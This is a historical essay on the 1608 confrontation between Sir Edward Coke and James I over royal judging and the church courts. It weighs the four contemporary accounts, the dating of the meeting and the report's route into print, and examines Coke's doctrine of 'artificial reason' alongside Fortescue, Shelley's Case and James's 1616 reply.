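The first half of the maxim raises a different problem for Coke, because if the king is under no man, he is not under the judges. A passage attributed to Bracton, which Usher quotes in a footnote, goes further and says that if the king is without a bridle, meaning without law, others ought to put one on him. A note added to a later edition of Coke's report names the earls and barons, alongside God and the law, as the king's superiors. Coke used neither idea, understandably, since he was facing an angry king.

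On its own, Bracton's maxim requires the king to obey the law but does not establish who can enforce that duty. James could accept nearly all of that, and in 1610 he told Parliament much the same. He and Coke still disagreed about who should decide what the law required when the king and his judges read it differently, and the maxim does not settle that question.

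## What happened when Coke and James met?

Coke has the last word in his own report of the meeting, but he does not prevail in any of the three accounts by other people. In two of those, the Lord Treasurer kneels to calm the king, and in one Coke himself is on the floor.

Usher printed all four accounts of the meeting in *James I and Sir Edward Coke*: Coke's own, notes taken in the room, and two letters passing on news. Coke's account is the longest and he had the most to gain from it, so the others are a better starting point.

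### Notes taken in the room

Sir Julius Caesar, under-treasurer of the Exchequer, made notes at important council meetings and dated them carefully. He was both a doctor of civil law and a prominent member of the Inner Temple, the society of common lawyers to which Coke belonged. He had also been a master of requests, a post that had probably brought him into conflict with the common-law judges. Usher nevertheless thought him unbiased, and Caesar had little reason to embellish notes he made for his own use.

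According to Caesar, James began by saying that he had not come to make or hear orations. He first demanded an answer about four English counties that the common lawyers wanted to remove from the authority of the council governing Wales and its borders. He then asked whether a tithe suit had to move to a common-law court if the defendant pleaded a customary payment or a contract, as in the farmer's dispute over hay. James thought that moving such suits would leave the church courts with no tithe cases. He said that the judges quoted statutes and insisted on interpreting them themselves, as Catholics did with scripture.

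Caesar records only six words from Coke: "The comon lawe protecteth the king". James called this "a traitorous speech", because the king protected the law and not the other way round. He said that the king made both judges and bishops, and that if the judges let nobody else interpret the laws, they could easily turn the laws into "shipmens hose", a sailor's baggy breeches. Caesar then wrote "the lord treasurer" and crossed it out. James ended more calmly, telling both sides to look for precedents and promising to hear them when he returned.

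### Two letters with the news

John Hercy described the meeting in a letter to the Earl of Shrewsbury on 25 November 1608. He was repeating what he had heard, but he had no known stake in the dispute. He wrote that Coke and all the common-law judges had gone before the king to answer the civil lawyers' complaints about prohibitions. Among "other offensive speeches", Coke had said that the laws defended the king. James told him that he spoke foolishly, and that God, not the laws, defended the king. Coke had also made a slighting remark about Sir Thomas Crompton, a civil lawyer, and James retorted that Crompton was as good a man as Coke.

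The Lord Treasurer then knelt and spoke up for Coke. James calmed down, looked graciously on the other judges and promised to maintain the common law. Hercy expected the matter to come back before the king in the week before Christmas. He admitted leaving out part of what he had heard, because he was short of time and the earl had probably heard it already.

The second letter, from Sir Rafe Boswell to a Dr Milborne, describes the scene that later writers most enjoy. Boswell wrote that Coke humbly asked the king to respect the common laws and to consider that the church courts' jurisdiction was "forren". James flew into a rage "as the like was neuer knowne in him" and raised his fist as if to strike. Coke "fell flatt on all fower" and begged pardon if his zeal had gone beyond his duty. James was not satisfied, so the Lord Treasurer knelt and pleaded for Coke. When James asked what business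 it was of his, the Treasurer replied that Coke had married his nearest kinswoman.

Boswell did not explain what Coke meant by "foreign". Coke may have meant that church law had grown up outside the law of the realm. But James was head of the Church, so he probably disliked hearing his own courts called foreign.

Usher says that none of these three writers had any interest in the quarrel, but that is not quite true of Boswell. Before describing the meeting in his letter, Boswell complains that Bancroft planned to challenge a royal grant in which Boswell had a share. He thought that the favour James had shown the archbishop at Whitehall had encouraged this plan. Boswell therefore had a reason to dwell on Bancroft's triumph, though he could have done so without inventing the detail of Coke on his hands and knees. He does not say that he was present at the meeting.

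### Where Coke's version differs

Coke's report doesn't mention the king's fist or the treasurer kneeling. It describes a debate about whether the king could take cases from his judges and decide them himself, whereas Caesar describes a discussion of tithe suits in which one remark angered the king.

In Coke's report, just before James takes offence, Coke tells him that the law "protected his majesty in safety and peace". Caesar and Hercy both heard about this remark, and Caesar and Coke both have James calling something treasonable in reply. But in Caesar's notes James objects to being protected by the law, whereas in Coke's report he objects to being under it.

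The two objections are related, since James evidently thought that a protector stands above whatever he protects. Still, the change helps Coke, because Bracton's maxim answers a king who denies that he is under the law very well, but doesn't answer one who says that God protects him.

### Which year?

The printed text of Coke's report dates the meeting to Sunday 10 November, in the Michaelmas term of the fifth year of James's reign (autumn 1607). But 10 November 1607 was a Tuesday. The Victorian historian S. R. Gardiner kept the year and moved the meeting to Sunday 8 November, when Nicholas Fuller's imprisonment was before the courts. Keeping the date and changing the year does not work, because the nearest years in which 10 November fell on a Sunday were 1605, when Coke was not yet a judge, and 1611, when Bancroft was dead.

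Caesar dated his notes 13 November 1608, which was a Sunday. Hercy, writing on a Friday twelve days later, put the meeting on "Sunday sennight" (the Sunday before last), which is the same date. The French copy of Coke's report that Usher printed also belongs to the sixth year of the reign, not the fifth.

The Lord Treasurer's identity is further evidence for 1608, though Usher did not use it. Boswell calls him Coke's uncle by marriage, which fits Robert Cecil, Earl of Salisbury, whose niece Coke had married. Cecil became Lord Treasurer only in May 1608, so a meeting in November 1607 would have had a different treasurer.

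One of Usher's arguments for dating the meeting to 1608 fails. He wrote that none of the accounts mentions the High Commission, so the meeting could not have concerned Fuller's case. Coke's account mentions the Commission in its opening sentence, in both the English text and the French text that Usher printed. The subject of the meeting therefore does not establish the year, but the other evidence for 1608 is strong enough without it.

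Boswell's letter survives only as a copy, and someone has written "Feb. 1608" on the outside. The English year then began on 25 March, so this would mean February 1609 in modern dating. Boswell's "Sunday last" would then be a different Sunday, and the raised fist would belong to another meeting. Usher rejected the date because it gives no day and is in a different handwriting from the rest. He is probably right, since Hercy also describes the treasurer on his knees, and two such scenes within three months would be a strange coincidence.

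Sunday 13 November 1608 is by far the best-supported date for the meeting. That would place it a year after the arguments over Fuller's release and make it the third known conference between James and the judges in twelve days. Some modern scholars give 1609, perhaps because the conferences on the church courts continued into that year. BAILII, a free database of British case law, still lists Coke's report under November 1607.

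### From Coke's notebooks to print

Coke never published the report. From 1579 he had recorded important cases in a series of notebooks. Baker (1972), in *Coke's Note-Books and the Sources of his Reports*, showed that the notebooks were in the catalogue of Coke's library, without his name on them, although an editor of the catalogue had believed they had already disappeared by the year he died. Baker also matched the surviving copies of the Twelfth Reports to particular notebooks.

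Charles I's government worried about Coke's writing years before he died. In January 1631 the Earl of Holland wrote to have Coke's unfinished book stopped. In the summer of 1634, when Coke was dying, Secretary of State Windebank seized his papers on the king's orders. A few days after Coke died in September, Charles had a trunk of papers brought to him at Bagshot and broken open. Garnett (2015), in *Why Good Lawyers are such Bad Historians*, says that the king wanted to go through them himself because he did not trust his lawyers. In December officials also emptied Coke's study at the Temple.

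In 1641 one of Coke's sons asked the House of Commons to have the papers returned to the heir, Sir Robert Coke. The king agreed, and the family got back "such as could be found". The notebooks were apparently not among them, since Baker found that they never returned to Holkham, the family's Norfolk estate.

At least one notebook reached Henry Twyford, a law publisher in the Middle Temple. According to its catalogue entry, Cambridge University Library's *Legal reports, 1608* is a 111-leaf volume in French that covers cases from Michaelmas 1608 to Easter 1610 and was in Twyford's shop in 1658. When more of Coke's reports were published in 1659, a notice in the book invited anyone who doubted them to visit the shop and see the original in Coke's handwriting.

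Usher wrote that there was no evidence that anyone had ever seen Coke's manuscripts, or that the French copies came from them. Both statements now look wrong. One copyist headed his selection with a note that it came from reports in Coke's own hand. Lawyers were also passing copies around well before the Twelfth Reports appeared in 1656, so the printers did not create the text, though they may have altered it. One surviving copy has notes dated 1635 and 1636, and in 1644 Peter Phesant transcribed another that Sir John Bramston, a former chief justice, had lent him.

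They handled the volume carelessly. Bulstrode complained about its errors and said that Coke had never prepared the contents for the press, but he still thought they were Coke's. The dates are especially unreliable. One report is dated 1611 although Bancroft, who died in November 1610, takes part in it. His name is in a different handwriting in the French copy of that report, so a later reader may have added it. In another report, *Chancey's Case*, the printed book has 1611 where the French copies correctly have 1610.

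That is also a good reason to prefer the French copy's date for *Prohibitions del Roy*. A second manuscript, catalogued by Cambridge University Library as *Sir Edward Coke's reports, 4-6 James I*, slightly supports that date. It stops at about the point where *Prohibitions del Roy* appears in the printed volume. If the copyist kept the cases in order, the last entries should come from the sixth year of the reign.

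### Did Coke combine several meetings?

Usher thought that Coke had reworked real events rather than invented the story. In his view, Coke sat through several conferences, growing impatient as James described his own powers, and finally spoke out on 13 November. When Coke later wrote his account, to show posterity that he had been right, he could not remember exactly who had said what and when, so he combined the king's best remarks from several meetings and composed replies that were probably longer than anything he had said aloud.

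Caesar's notes of the earlier conferences are the best evidence for this theory. He recorded that on 2 November James claimed to be the supreme judge and called the other judges his "shadows and ministers". On 6 November, Caesar wrote, James said that he was only "of six yeres standing in English Lawes" but that he shared in reason, and that law consisted of reason. This is almost exactly what Coke has him say in *Prohibitions del Roy*. At the same meeting James said that questioning the long-established practice of English kings in such matters was little better than treason.

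So James did make the argument about reason, but at a meeting about the council in Wales, a week before the one that Coke seems to describe. He may have repeated it on 13 November, since he was fond of the point and Caesar's sparse notes could have left it out. It is simpler to suppose that Coke moved it to the later meeting. Either way, Caesar's note makes it unlikely that Coke made the argument up. It also records James admitting how little English law he had studied, the weakness that Coke picks out in his reply.

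Other parts of Usher's case are less convincing. He argued that James would never have allowed a debate on his own prerogative, citing statements James made years later. But James raised the subject himself on 2 November, so Coke only had to disagree with him to start a debate.

Usher also asked why Coke had said nothing at the earlier meetings, and concluded that he lacked the courage. But Caesar wrote "The King" above these fragments, so they may not include anyone's replies. Coke did speak on 6 November, about the judges' oath not to delay justice. James told him that the king would interpret that oath, and that judges who disobeyed his orders in such a matter deserved to be hanged. Coke still went on arguing a week later, which took some courage.

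Usher was wrong about the language too. He wrote that the "finely turned English phrases" belonged to the translator of 1656 and not to Coke. But the French text printed in Usher's own article has *le artificiall reson et Judgment del ley*, so the translator did not invent the phrase "artificial reason". The French also has the image of the law as a golden measuring rod. Usher suspected the editor of borrowing it from a pamphlet by Fuller, printed in 1607 and again in 1641, which called it a blessing to have the law as the measuring rod and the judges as the measurers. If anyone borrowed the image from Fuller, it was more likely Coke, who knew Fuller's case well. This doesn't prove that Coke said these words to the king, but they were in his written account before anyone translated it.

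### How much of the story survives?

The table sorts the main claims by the evidence for them.

| Claim | Who reports it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Coke said that the law protected the king | Caesar, Hercy, Coke | Established |
| James lost his temper with Coke | All four | Established |
| The Lord Treasurer calmed the king | Hercy and Boswell, with a crossed-out mention in Caesar | Established |
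| James spoke of treason | Caesar, Coke | Established |
| James said that he had reason, as the judges did | Coke, and Caesar under 6 November | Established, but perhaps not on 13 November |
| Coke replied that judging took special training | Coke | Probable |
| Coke denied that a king could judge in person | Coke | Probable |
| James raised his fist and Coke fell on all fours | Boswell | Unsupported by a second account |
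| Coke quoted Bracton to the king | Coke | Unsupported by a second account |
| All the judges agreed with Coke | Coke | Unsupported by a second account |

Coke probably did make the reply about training, because it answers something that James certainly said and Coke recorded it in terms that suit the occasion. He probably also denied that a king could judge, since James had claimed that power only days earlier and Hercy says that Coke gave offence in several ways. He seems less likely to have recited the long string of precedents, because James had just said that he did not want to hear orations, and it is hard to imagine him sitting quietly through them.

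Garnett accepts Boswell's scene and says that James tried to punch Coke, who left both the blow and his own "adroit if undignified response" out of his report. This may be right, since Coke had good reason to omit it and begging for pardon on the floor was a sensible thing to do in front of an angry king. But "offering to strike" could mean no more than a threat. Only Boswell mentions it, and his story, though plausible and from the right week, is gossip. Usher thought the others left it out because they would not have wanted such a thing on paper. That may be true of Hercy, who was writing to an earl, but it is a poor explanation for the omission from Caesar's private notes.

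The Bracton quotation deserves the same caution, although lawyers have usually trusted it more. Usher thought that Coke probably never quoted Bracton at this meeting. The other accounts don't mention the quotation, but this is weak evidence, because Caesar records only six words from Coke and the two letter-writers were summarising. The order of events is a bigger problem. Coke says that he calmly quoted Bracton after the king's outburst, and that this ended the conversation. Hercy and Boswell both say that the outburst led to the treasurer's plea, and Boswell adds an apology from Coke. Coke could have cited Bracton earlier or on another day, but the other accounts do not fit his claim that the quotation ended the meeting.

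Hercy confirms that the judges were all present, but his account casts doubt on whether they openly agreed with Coke. He says that James singled out Coke for a sharp rebuke and then treated the others graciously. They may well have shared Coke's legal opinion, but James would probably have been less gracious if they had said so.

The meeting ended without a winner. James did not rule on tithes or on his own power to judge, and sent both sides away to find precedents.

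### Was Coke defying the Crown?

Usher concluded that Coke did not "successfully beard the king", and the evidence of that afternoon supports him. But Coke may have had reasons beyond vanity for writing the account he did. Garnett connects it with a wider fear. James wanted to unite England and Scotland, and Coke and many others thought that uniting their laws would destroy the common law as surely as a conquest would. Coke therefore set out to show that English law was older than any king and that kings owed their position to it. If so, James had little reason to object to the claim that the law protected him. Garnett also thinks that Coke used history as an advocate would, choosing the records that suited his case, and he may have been just as selective in describing his own meeting with James.

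Coke's interest in prohibitions began before James arrived in England, and he had been collecting cases on them since Elizabeth's reign. *Allen Boyer reviews Sir John Baker* discusses an edition of Coke's notebooks designed to show his thinking before he became a judge in 1606. Boyer finds Coke already exploring the issues he would later dispute with the High Commission, though the prohibitions in these notebooks mostly concern tithes.

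There is also a good case for reading Coke's remark about protection as loyal. He had spent years prosecuting traitors, and as a judge he often targeted subjects who misused royal authority, such as corrupt officials and vexatious litigants. He regarded the common-law courts as the king's own. They saved the king from blame for injustice by correcting everyone else who acted in his name. In 1614 Coke told a group of newly promoted lawyers that the common law had three enemies: people who twisted it, "Romanists" and flatterers. He did not include kings, although an archbishop who told James that he could decide any case he liked might have counted as a flatterer.

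On this view, Coke thought he was doing James a service, but James took it as an insult. Their later dealings suggest that neither man saw their 1608 quarrel as a final break. James kept Coke on the bench for another eight years and made him chief justice of King's Bench in 1613. James dismissed him in 1616 but received him at Newmarket within months, where the letter-writer John Chamberlain reported that Coke was "as jocund and joviall as ever he was".

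David Jenkins, a royalist judge who may have known Coke, went further. He wrote that a few passages in the posthumous books seemed to "bridle the sovereign", and that Coke would strike them out if he could rise from the dead. He also wondered whether Coke had written them. Jenkins had lived through a civil war in which the king's enemies used Coke's books, so he had his own reasons to want Coke back on the royal side. The French manuscripts give little support to his doubts about *Prohibitions del Roy*.

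Coke could sincerely want a strong monarchy and still refuse to let the monarch judge, because he thought the king's authority was safest when the king's courts exercised it. But this left the judges to decide what was good for the king's authority. James saw the difficulty, and Caesar's notes suggest that it bothered him at least as much as the six words about protection. He had objected to judges who quoted the statutes but let no one else interpret them.

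## What did Coke mean by artificial reason?

James was objecting to artificial reason when he complained that the judges let nobody else interpret the statutes, whether or not Coke used the phrase in front of him. The doctrine is Coke's own. He explained it most fully twenty years later, in a book that raises none of the doubts surrounding the Twelfth Reports. He published *The first part of the Institutes of the lawes of England* himself in 1628, and a corrected second edition followed in 1629, five years before he died.

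The book, which lawyers usually call *Coke upon Littleton*, is a commentary on a treatise about landholding by the fifteenth-century judge Sir Thomas Littleton. In his subtitle Coke described Littleton as "not the name of a lawyer onely, but of the law it selfe". He went through the treatise phrase by phrase, adding what he thought a student should know. In section 138 he reached the words "against reason".

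### A wedding gift and an oath

Section 138 deals with a small question of land law. A man could give land to a couple on their marriage in "frankmarriage", which freed them and their descendants from the usual services for four generations. Littleton asked whether the couple still owed the donor fealty, the oath of loyalty that a tenant swore to his lord. Clergy who held land in "frankalmoin", in return for prayers, did not have to swear it. Littleton thought the married couple did, because the clergy at least prayed for their lord, but a couple who did not swear fealty would do nothing for him, and that would be "inconvenient and against reason".

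Littleton concluded that a couple given land as a wedding gift must owe something for it. His conclusion depends on a maxim that Coke supplied in his commentary, that nobody in England holds land without owing some service for it, spiritual or temporal. Most people would see nothing unreasonable in a wedding gift that came with no duties. Such a gift would be against reason only because it would conflict with the rest of the law, and a reader has to know the rest of the law to see that.

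Coke wrote that "reason is the life of the law" and that the common law was nothing else but reason. By this he meant an "artificiall perfection of reason, gotten by long study, observation, and experience", not the natural reason that everyone has. He based this on a Latin maxim, *nemo nascitur artifex* (nobody is born a craftsman).

Coke then argued that even if one person had all the reason now scattered among many heads, he could not make a law as good as England's, because "an infinite number of grave and learned men" had refined it over many ages. He concluded that nobody should try to be wiser than the law by using his private reason. The philosopher Hobbes attacked these lines in *The English Works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury*, and the judge Sir Matthew Hale defended Coke.

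Coke used "artificial" to mean "made by art", as a chair is, rather than fake, as the word now suggests. Berman, in *The Origins of Historical Jurisprudence* (1994), paraphrases "artificial reason" as "crafted reason". Coke also saw some value in natural reason. In *Calvin's Case*, about the rights of Scots in England, he accepted that the law of nature was part of English law, and in *Dr Bonham's Case* he appealed to common right and reason even against a statute. But he did not think natural reason could decide an ordinary lawsuit by itself.

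Coke's explanation treats two different kinds of reason as the same. Reason "gotten by long study" is an ability that a person acquires. Reason that many generations have refined is a body of law, which no one person made or could hold in his head. They are different because Coke's warning against being wiser than the law applies even to judges, who have the trained ability. He had said as much in the preface to the fourth volume of his *Reports*, where he quoted advice he attributed to Aristotle, that it is better to judge by the laws and their text than by one's own knowledge and opinion.

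### Twenty years at the Inns

In the preface to the third volume of his *Reports*, published in 1602, Coke described how a lawyer acquired this ability. A student, usually fresh from Oxford or Cambridge, started at one of eight Inns of Chancery, which had about forty members each and taught the elements of law. He then moved to one of the four Inns of Court, such as Coke's Inner Temple. By Coke's count, each of these had more than twenty readers, about three times as many utter-barristers, and 160 to 180 younger men.

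Students at the Inns of Court learned largely by arguing. A senior lawyer called a reader lectured to the Inn and set invented cases for students, called mootmen, to argue aloud. After about eight years, a mootman could become an utter-barrister. After at least twelve more, he could become a bencher, one of the Inn's senior members. The king chose his serjeants, the highest rank of pleaders, from among the readers, and his judges from among the serjeants. James therefore appointed his judges from men whom the Inns had already trained and promoted.

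Coke called the Inns the most famous university in the world for any single human science. He also thought that a man could study English law all his life and still have more to learn about it.

Part of the difficulty was the language. In 1581 Coke defended Edmund Denny, a Norfolk vicar, in what his modern editor, Sheppard, calls his first big case. Denny had accused Lord Cromwell, a local nobleman, of liking people who maintained sedition against the queen. Cromwell sued under a statute of Richard II that protected great men from false news and *messoinges*, the law French for "lies". The English translation of the statute had "messages", and Cromwell's lawyer copied the mistake into his claim. Coke went back to the French and won. Cromwell's lawyer lost because he had not read the original, not because he lacked intelligence. But the outcome had nothing to do with whether Denny had slandered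 anyone, and a layman might well have questioned whether this was the perfection of reason.

"Observation and experience" meant learning which arguments worked in which cases. Coke told students that lawyers' pleadings were among the best proofs of what the law was. He also taught them how to argue from disuse. The Statute of Merton of 1236 forbade guardians to marry their wards to people of lower rank. Littleton held that nobody could sue under it, because in more than two centuries nobody had. Coke agreed, reasoning that if the law allowed such a suit, someone would have brought one.

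Yet the *First Part of the Institutes* also contains a tithe case of 1601 in which disuse counted for almost nothing. A parishioner of Edmonton claimed that a fixed payment had replaced his tithe of lambs. The jury found that the custom was ancient, but that he had handed over actual lambs for the last twenty years. The vicar argued that the parishioner had therefore given up the custom. The judges decided for the parishioner, though most people would probably agree with the vicar. They reasoned that twenty years of neglect did not destroy a right that had once existed.

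A trained lawyer could reconcile the two rulings by saying that long disuse is good evidence that a right never existed, but poor evidence that an established right has ended. This distinction is awkward for Coke's own argument against James, that kings could not judge because none had done so since the Conquest. If kings had once had the right, as Bracton seems to have thought, a lawyer for James could have cited the ruling on the lambs of Edmonton to argue that they still had it. Coke would presumably have replied that five centuries is much longer than twenty years, and that a royal power is not a property right.

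Coke thought a good judge needed more than learning. In the preface to his fourth volume, he wrote that judges need understanding, authority and will. He warned them against gifts, affection, entreaty, anger, haste and "peevish delay", none of which has much to do with knowledge of the law. Boyer's chapter on artificial reason takes its title from Coke's three requirements.

The same preface, written early in James's reign and full of praise for him, also quotes Bracton's maxim that the king is under God and the law. Coke had therefore printed the maxim several years before the 1608 meeting. He certainly knew it by then, but this does not prove that he quoted it to James.

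### Fortescue's advice to a prince

More than a century before Coke's meeting with James, Sir John Fortescue, a former chief justice, argued that a king should leave judging to people with about twenty years' training. Lawyers cited him for the claim that no English king gave judgment himself. His book, written around 1470, is a conversation between an exiled chancellor and a young prince who prefers riding and fighting to study. Robert Mulcaster's English translation of 1567 made it available to readers without Latin.

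In Fortescue's *A learned commendation of the politique lawes of Englande*, the chancellor wants the prince to learn some law, but not too much. The chancellor begins with Aristotle's view that we know a subject when we know its causes, principles and elements. The elements of English law are custom, statute and the law of nature. Its principles are maxims, which nobody can prove by argument. People learn them by induction, through their senses and memory.

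A prince can learn this much in a year, with military exercises for recreation. The chancellor compares him to an ordinary Christian, who knows the commandments and the sacraments and leaves the other mysteries of theology to the Church's leaders. He also points out that the prince is a competent grammarian without having mastered every branch of grammar. The "mysteries" of the law belong to the judges and serjeants, because the exact knowledge a judge needs can hardly be gained in twenty years. EBSCO's *John Fortescue* reports Fortescue's statement elsewhere that nobody became a serjeant with less than sixteen years of study.

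James told the judges in 1608 that he was of six years' standing in English law. By Fortescue's standards, that was six times what a prince needed but less than a third of what a judge needed.

Fortescue, however, was giving advice. His chancellor tells the prince that he will do justice better through others than by himself, and that all the judgments of the realm are still his. The chancellor does not say that a prince who judged in person would be breaking the law. Coke adopted the view that judging needs long training and used it to support a much stronger conclusion, that the king had no power to judge at all.

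Fortescue's remark about maxims is more useful to Coke than his figure of twenty years. If some of the law's starting points cannot be proved, a clever person cannot work them out by reasoning alone. He has to learn them from books or other lawyers, as he would learn the words of a foreign language.

### To A for life, then to A's heirs

A rule that takes its name from *Shelley's Case*, which Coke also argued in 1581, is a good example. Suppose that a landowner gives a farm "to A for life, then to A's heirs". This looks like two gifts. A gets the farm until he dies, and then it goes to whoever his heirs turn out to be. A's eldest son might reasonably expect to have it one day, and might think that his father could not sell it in the meantime. The son would be wrong, for the following reasons:

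1. Lawyers had long used the word "heirs" to state how large a gift was. A grant "to A and his heirs" made A the full owner. The heirs got nothing from it directly, and A could sell the land the next day.
2. Lawyers called words used in this way "words of limitation". They called words that named a new recipient "words of purchase", even if nobody paid anything.
3. Under the rule, if a grant gives someone land for life and also gives a later interest to his heirs, "heirs" is always a word of limitation.
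4. A therefore receives both the life interest and everything that comes after it. The two merge, and he owns the farm outright.

The original dispute depended on the same distinction. Edward Shelley had two sons. Henry, the elder, died before his father, leaving a daughter and a pregnant widow. Edward then used a collusive lawsuit, called a recovery, to resettle his manor. It was to go to him for life, to some friends for twenty-four years, and then to the "heirs male" of his body. He died between five and six in the morning on the day the court gave judgment in the recovery. Richard, the younger son, took possession and leased land to a man named Nicholas Wolfe. Eight weeks after Edward's death, Henry's widow gave birth to a boy.

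If "heirs male" named a new recipient, Richard had fitted the description when the gift took effect and could keep the land. If the words only defined the extent of Edward's own interest, the land passed by inheritance, and the baby came before his uncle Richard because he was the elder son's son. Coke was one of three lawyers who argued for the boy, and the boy won. Coke also wrote the report that made the case famous and taught later lawyers the rule.

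General intelligence would not have led anyone to this rule. A sensible reader asks what the giver wanted, and a man who writes "to A for life, then to A's heirs" plainly wants the heirs to have the farm. The lawyers in *Shelley's Case* did discuss at length what Edward had wanted, but the rule Coke's side stated did not depend on it. Small changes in wording also mattered. If the grant gave A the land for a number of years instead of for life, his heirs could take as new recipients. If it said "heir" instead of "heirs", the heir took in his own right, but only for life. The understanding of people that helped Solomon, James's model of a royal judge, identify a baby's true mother would not have helped him work out that a missing "s" changed who owned a farm.

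The reason for the rule is also hard to guess. Sheppard describes it as a deliberate attempt to make land easier to sell by limiting feudal restraints. But it also suited feudal lords, because when a young heir inherited land, they had rights over him that they did not have over a new recipient. Coke's side traced the rule back to cases from the reign of Edward III. It may have begun for one purpose and survived for another, which fits Coke's picture of a law that no single mind designed. It is less obvious that such a rule belongs to the perfection of reason, since a critic could call it a trap for people who write their own wills.

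Anyone can learn the rule in a few minutes, but it takes training to know that the grant is less clear than it seems and that there is a rule to look up. An untrained person finds the wording perfectly clear, so he has no reason to open a book.

### Skill, inheritance or professional opinion?

Scholars still disagree about what Coke meant by artificial reason. According to Legal History Blog's *Keener on Coke's Artificial Reasoning* (2024), B. T. Keener argues that historians have celebrated the phrase without adequately understanding its specific content. Modern accounts treat artificial reason as a trained skill, a store of inherited wisdom or the settled opinion of a profession. Most accounts combine these ideas, but each idea implies a different answer to whether an outsider like James could have acquired artificial reason.

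The legal historian Charles Gray, whom Berman quotes, comes closest to treating artificial reason as a skill, which he calls "the legal imagination". A person of good sense may find an answer to a new case that seems right in itself, but a lawyer also sees whether that answer would upset rules that the courts use for other purposes. Littleton did this with the wedding gift. Gerald Postema, whose study of Bentham and the common law Lobban (2022) discusses in *Postema and the Common Law Tradition*, similarly emphasises reasoning by analogy from one case to another.

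An outsider can acquire a skill by training, as every lawyer had. On this view, James could have become as able as a judge if he had had time to train. Coke even recommended that princes study law, writing in *Preface to the 2nd Part of the Reports* that no learning was so excellent "both for Prince and Subject" as knowledge of laws. The training did not always take twenty years, since Coke was twenty-nine when he argued *Shelley's Case*.

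If artificial reason is a skill, though, common lawyers were not the only people who had it. Berman points out that the idea could apply equally to Roman or church law, where an expert also understands the subject better than a beginner. Bancroft's civil lawyers had their own long training. A common lawyer might use his skill to decide a tithe case, but he could not use it to show that the case belonged at Westminster rather than in the bishop's court, which was the question that had brought both sides before the king.

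Berman himself puts more weight on inheritance. He argues that earlier philosophers had treated reason as a faculty all human beings share, and that Coke added "historical reason", Berman's term for the accumulated reasoning of many generations of English lawyers. John Lewis, in a 1968 article that Berman also quotes, held that Coke used reason as a principle to make English law internally consistent. Both scholars treat artificial reason as a quality of the law at least as much as of the lawyer.

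Coke gave an example of how the law improved with time. In 1285 a statute let landowners tie up land in one family for ever, by barring each holder from selling it for longer than his own lifetime. Coke wrote that this caused so much trouble that, after two hundred years, "necessitie" led to a way round it. This was the recovery, the collusive lawsuit that Edward Shelley used. The example supports Coke's claim that experience exposes faults which the makers of a law did not foresee. But the remedy took two centuries, and Parliament could have repealed the statute much sooner.

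If artificial reason is a store of this kind, nobody possesses all of it, and anyone who can read may consult it. Coke did more than any other lawyer of his time to make it accessible. He published eleven volumes of *Reports*, and Liberty Fund's *The Selected Writings of Sir Edward Coke* (2005) describes the *Institutes* as books meant for laymen as well as lawyers. James could have drawn on the store through books and advisers without spending twenty years at an Inn. The judges would still have known it better, which is a reason for the king to take their advice but not to leave the decision to them.

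The old legal sources could also support opposite answers. As a judge, Coke held that a prisoner whom the Privy Council had committed had no right to bail. He changed his mind as a member of Parliament, after the government had imprisoned some of his colleagues. He explained that he had relied on William Staunford's book, that "my guide had deceived me", and that other precedents and statutes had now convinced him otherwise. Berman argues that experience sent Coke back to history, which then confirmed what he had learned. That is fair, but the old records had been there all along, and Coke went looking for them once he had a reason to want a different answer.

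The legal scholar David Sugarman is less sympathetic. He writes that Coke wanted legal education to convey "the secrets of the law", and that Coke's admirers celebrate him for separating lawyers' logic from everyone else's common sense. On this view, artificial reason is what the profession agrees to accept as good legal argument. Postema makes a related but kinder claim, that the common law rests on a shared conviction that certain rules are the law of the land. Section 199 of the *First Part of the Institutes* also offers support for this. Coke wrote there that the law is a rule but "mute", and that the king judges through his judges, who are the "speaking Law".

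An outsider could know everything the profession knew and still not share in this kind of reason, because his opinion would not count. The philosopher Jerome Bickenbach defends Coke on roughly these grounds. He treats legal argument as reasoning within an institution, so a king who imposed a result from outside might have the power to do so but not the authority. Of the three readings, only this one excludes a king as learned as Coke. But it makes the judges' position matter more than their wisdom, and Coke had told James that the difference between the king and the judges was study.

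Coke's favourite story about amateurs has the same weakness. In the preface to his third volume, he recalled that Cardinal Wolsey, Henry VIII's chief minister, had set up four special courts to hear poor people's complaints. One of them sat under a Dr Stokesley, who had "more learning then discretion to be a Judge". Crowds came at first, but they went back to the common law when they found that the courts were slow and their decisions were not legally binding. Coke's moral was that workmen should stick to their trade. But Stokesley's decisions bound nobody because his court lacked authority, and legal training would not have given it any.

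## Can an untrained person judge as well as a trained judge?

Stokesley had plenty of learning, but nobody had to obey him. James, by contrast, thought he had all the authority he needed to judge, but Coke told him he lacked the learning. Critics attacked Coke's answer for the next two hundred years. James himself said he had since learned the law, Hobbes said there was not much to learn, and many reformers said lawyers kept the law difficult because they made money from it.

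### A double apprenticeship

James replied in *A Speach in the Starre-Chamber* in June 1616, the year he dismissed Coke. He told the judges that the common law was a "mystery and skill best knowen vnto your selues", using "mystery" in the old sense of a craft. He conceded that much of the law was obscure to most people, and that the judges knew parts of it that seldom came up in practice because they could find the reasons in books and precedents.

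He then set a condition, which he put in two ways. He said he would never trust an interpretation that did not agree with "my common sense and reason". A little later he said he would not trust one if "other men which haue Logicke and common sense" could not understand the reason for it.

James seems not to have noticed that he was asking both to understand the judges' decisions and to agree with them, which are very different demands. A farmer who had never heard of words of limitation could follow a lawyer's explanation of why a grant of a farm "to A for life, then to A's heirs" makes A the outright owner, and still think the result absurd. It is fair to ask judges for reasons that an intelligent outsider can follow, and Coke, who published eleven volumes of reasons, had little reason to object. But if the king also has to agree with the result, he has a veto over every judgment in the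 country.

James also told the judges how to decide a doubtful question. They should take a major premise from "direct Lawe", add a minor premise from natural reason, and draw the conclusion. In the case of the Edmonton lambs, the parishioner keeps his fixed payment if the major premise is that neglect does not destroy an established right, but loses it if the premise is that long disuse shows there is no right. Lawyers accepted both propositions, and anyone can apply either once somebody has chosen it. Choosing well takes knowledge of many other cases, so James's method requires a trained lawyer at its first step.

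James had once seen Denmark, which seemed to manage without lawyers. Nobody there could bring an advocate to court, he said. The parties pleaded their own cause, and a man stood up and read out the law, "and there is an end". Somebody presumably still had to decide which passage to read. James wished that every kingdom could be so happy, but he accepted that England could not, because ingenious people and the variety of cases kept raising new questions.

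James expected the common lawyers to explain their mystery to any man of sense, but he was less demanding about other kinds of expertise. In the same speech he told the judges that it was unlawful to dispute the "mysterie" of the king's power, because this would expose the weakness of princes. He also complained that people failed to revere the churchmen who interpreted God's law.

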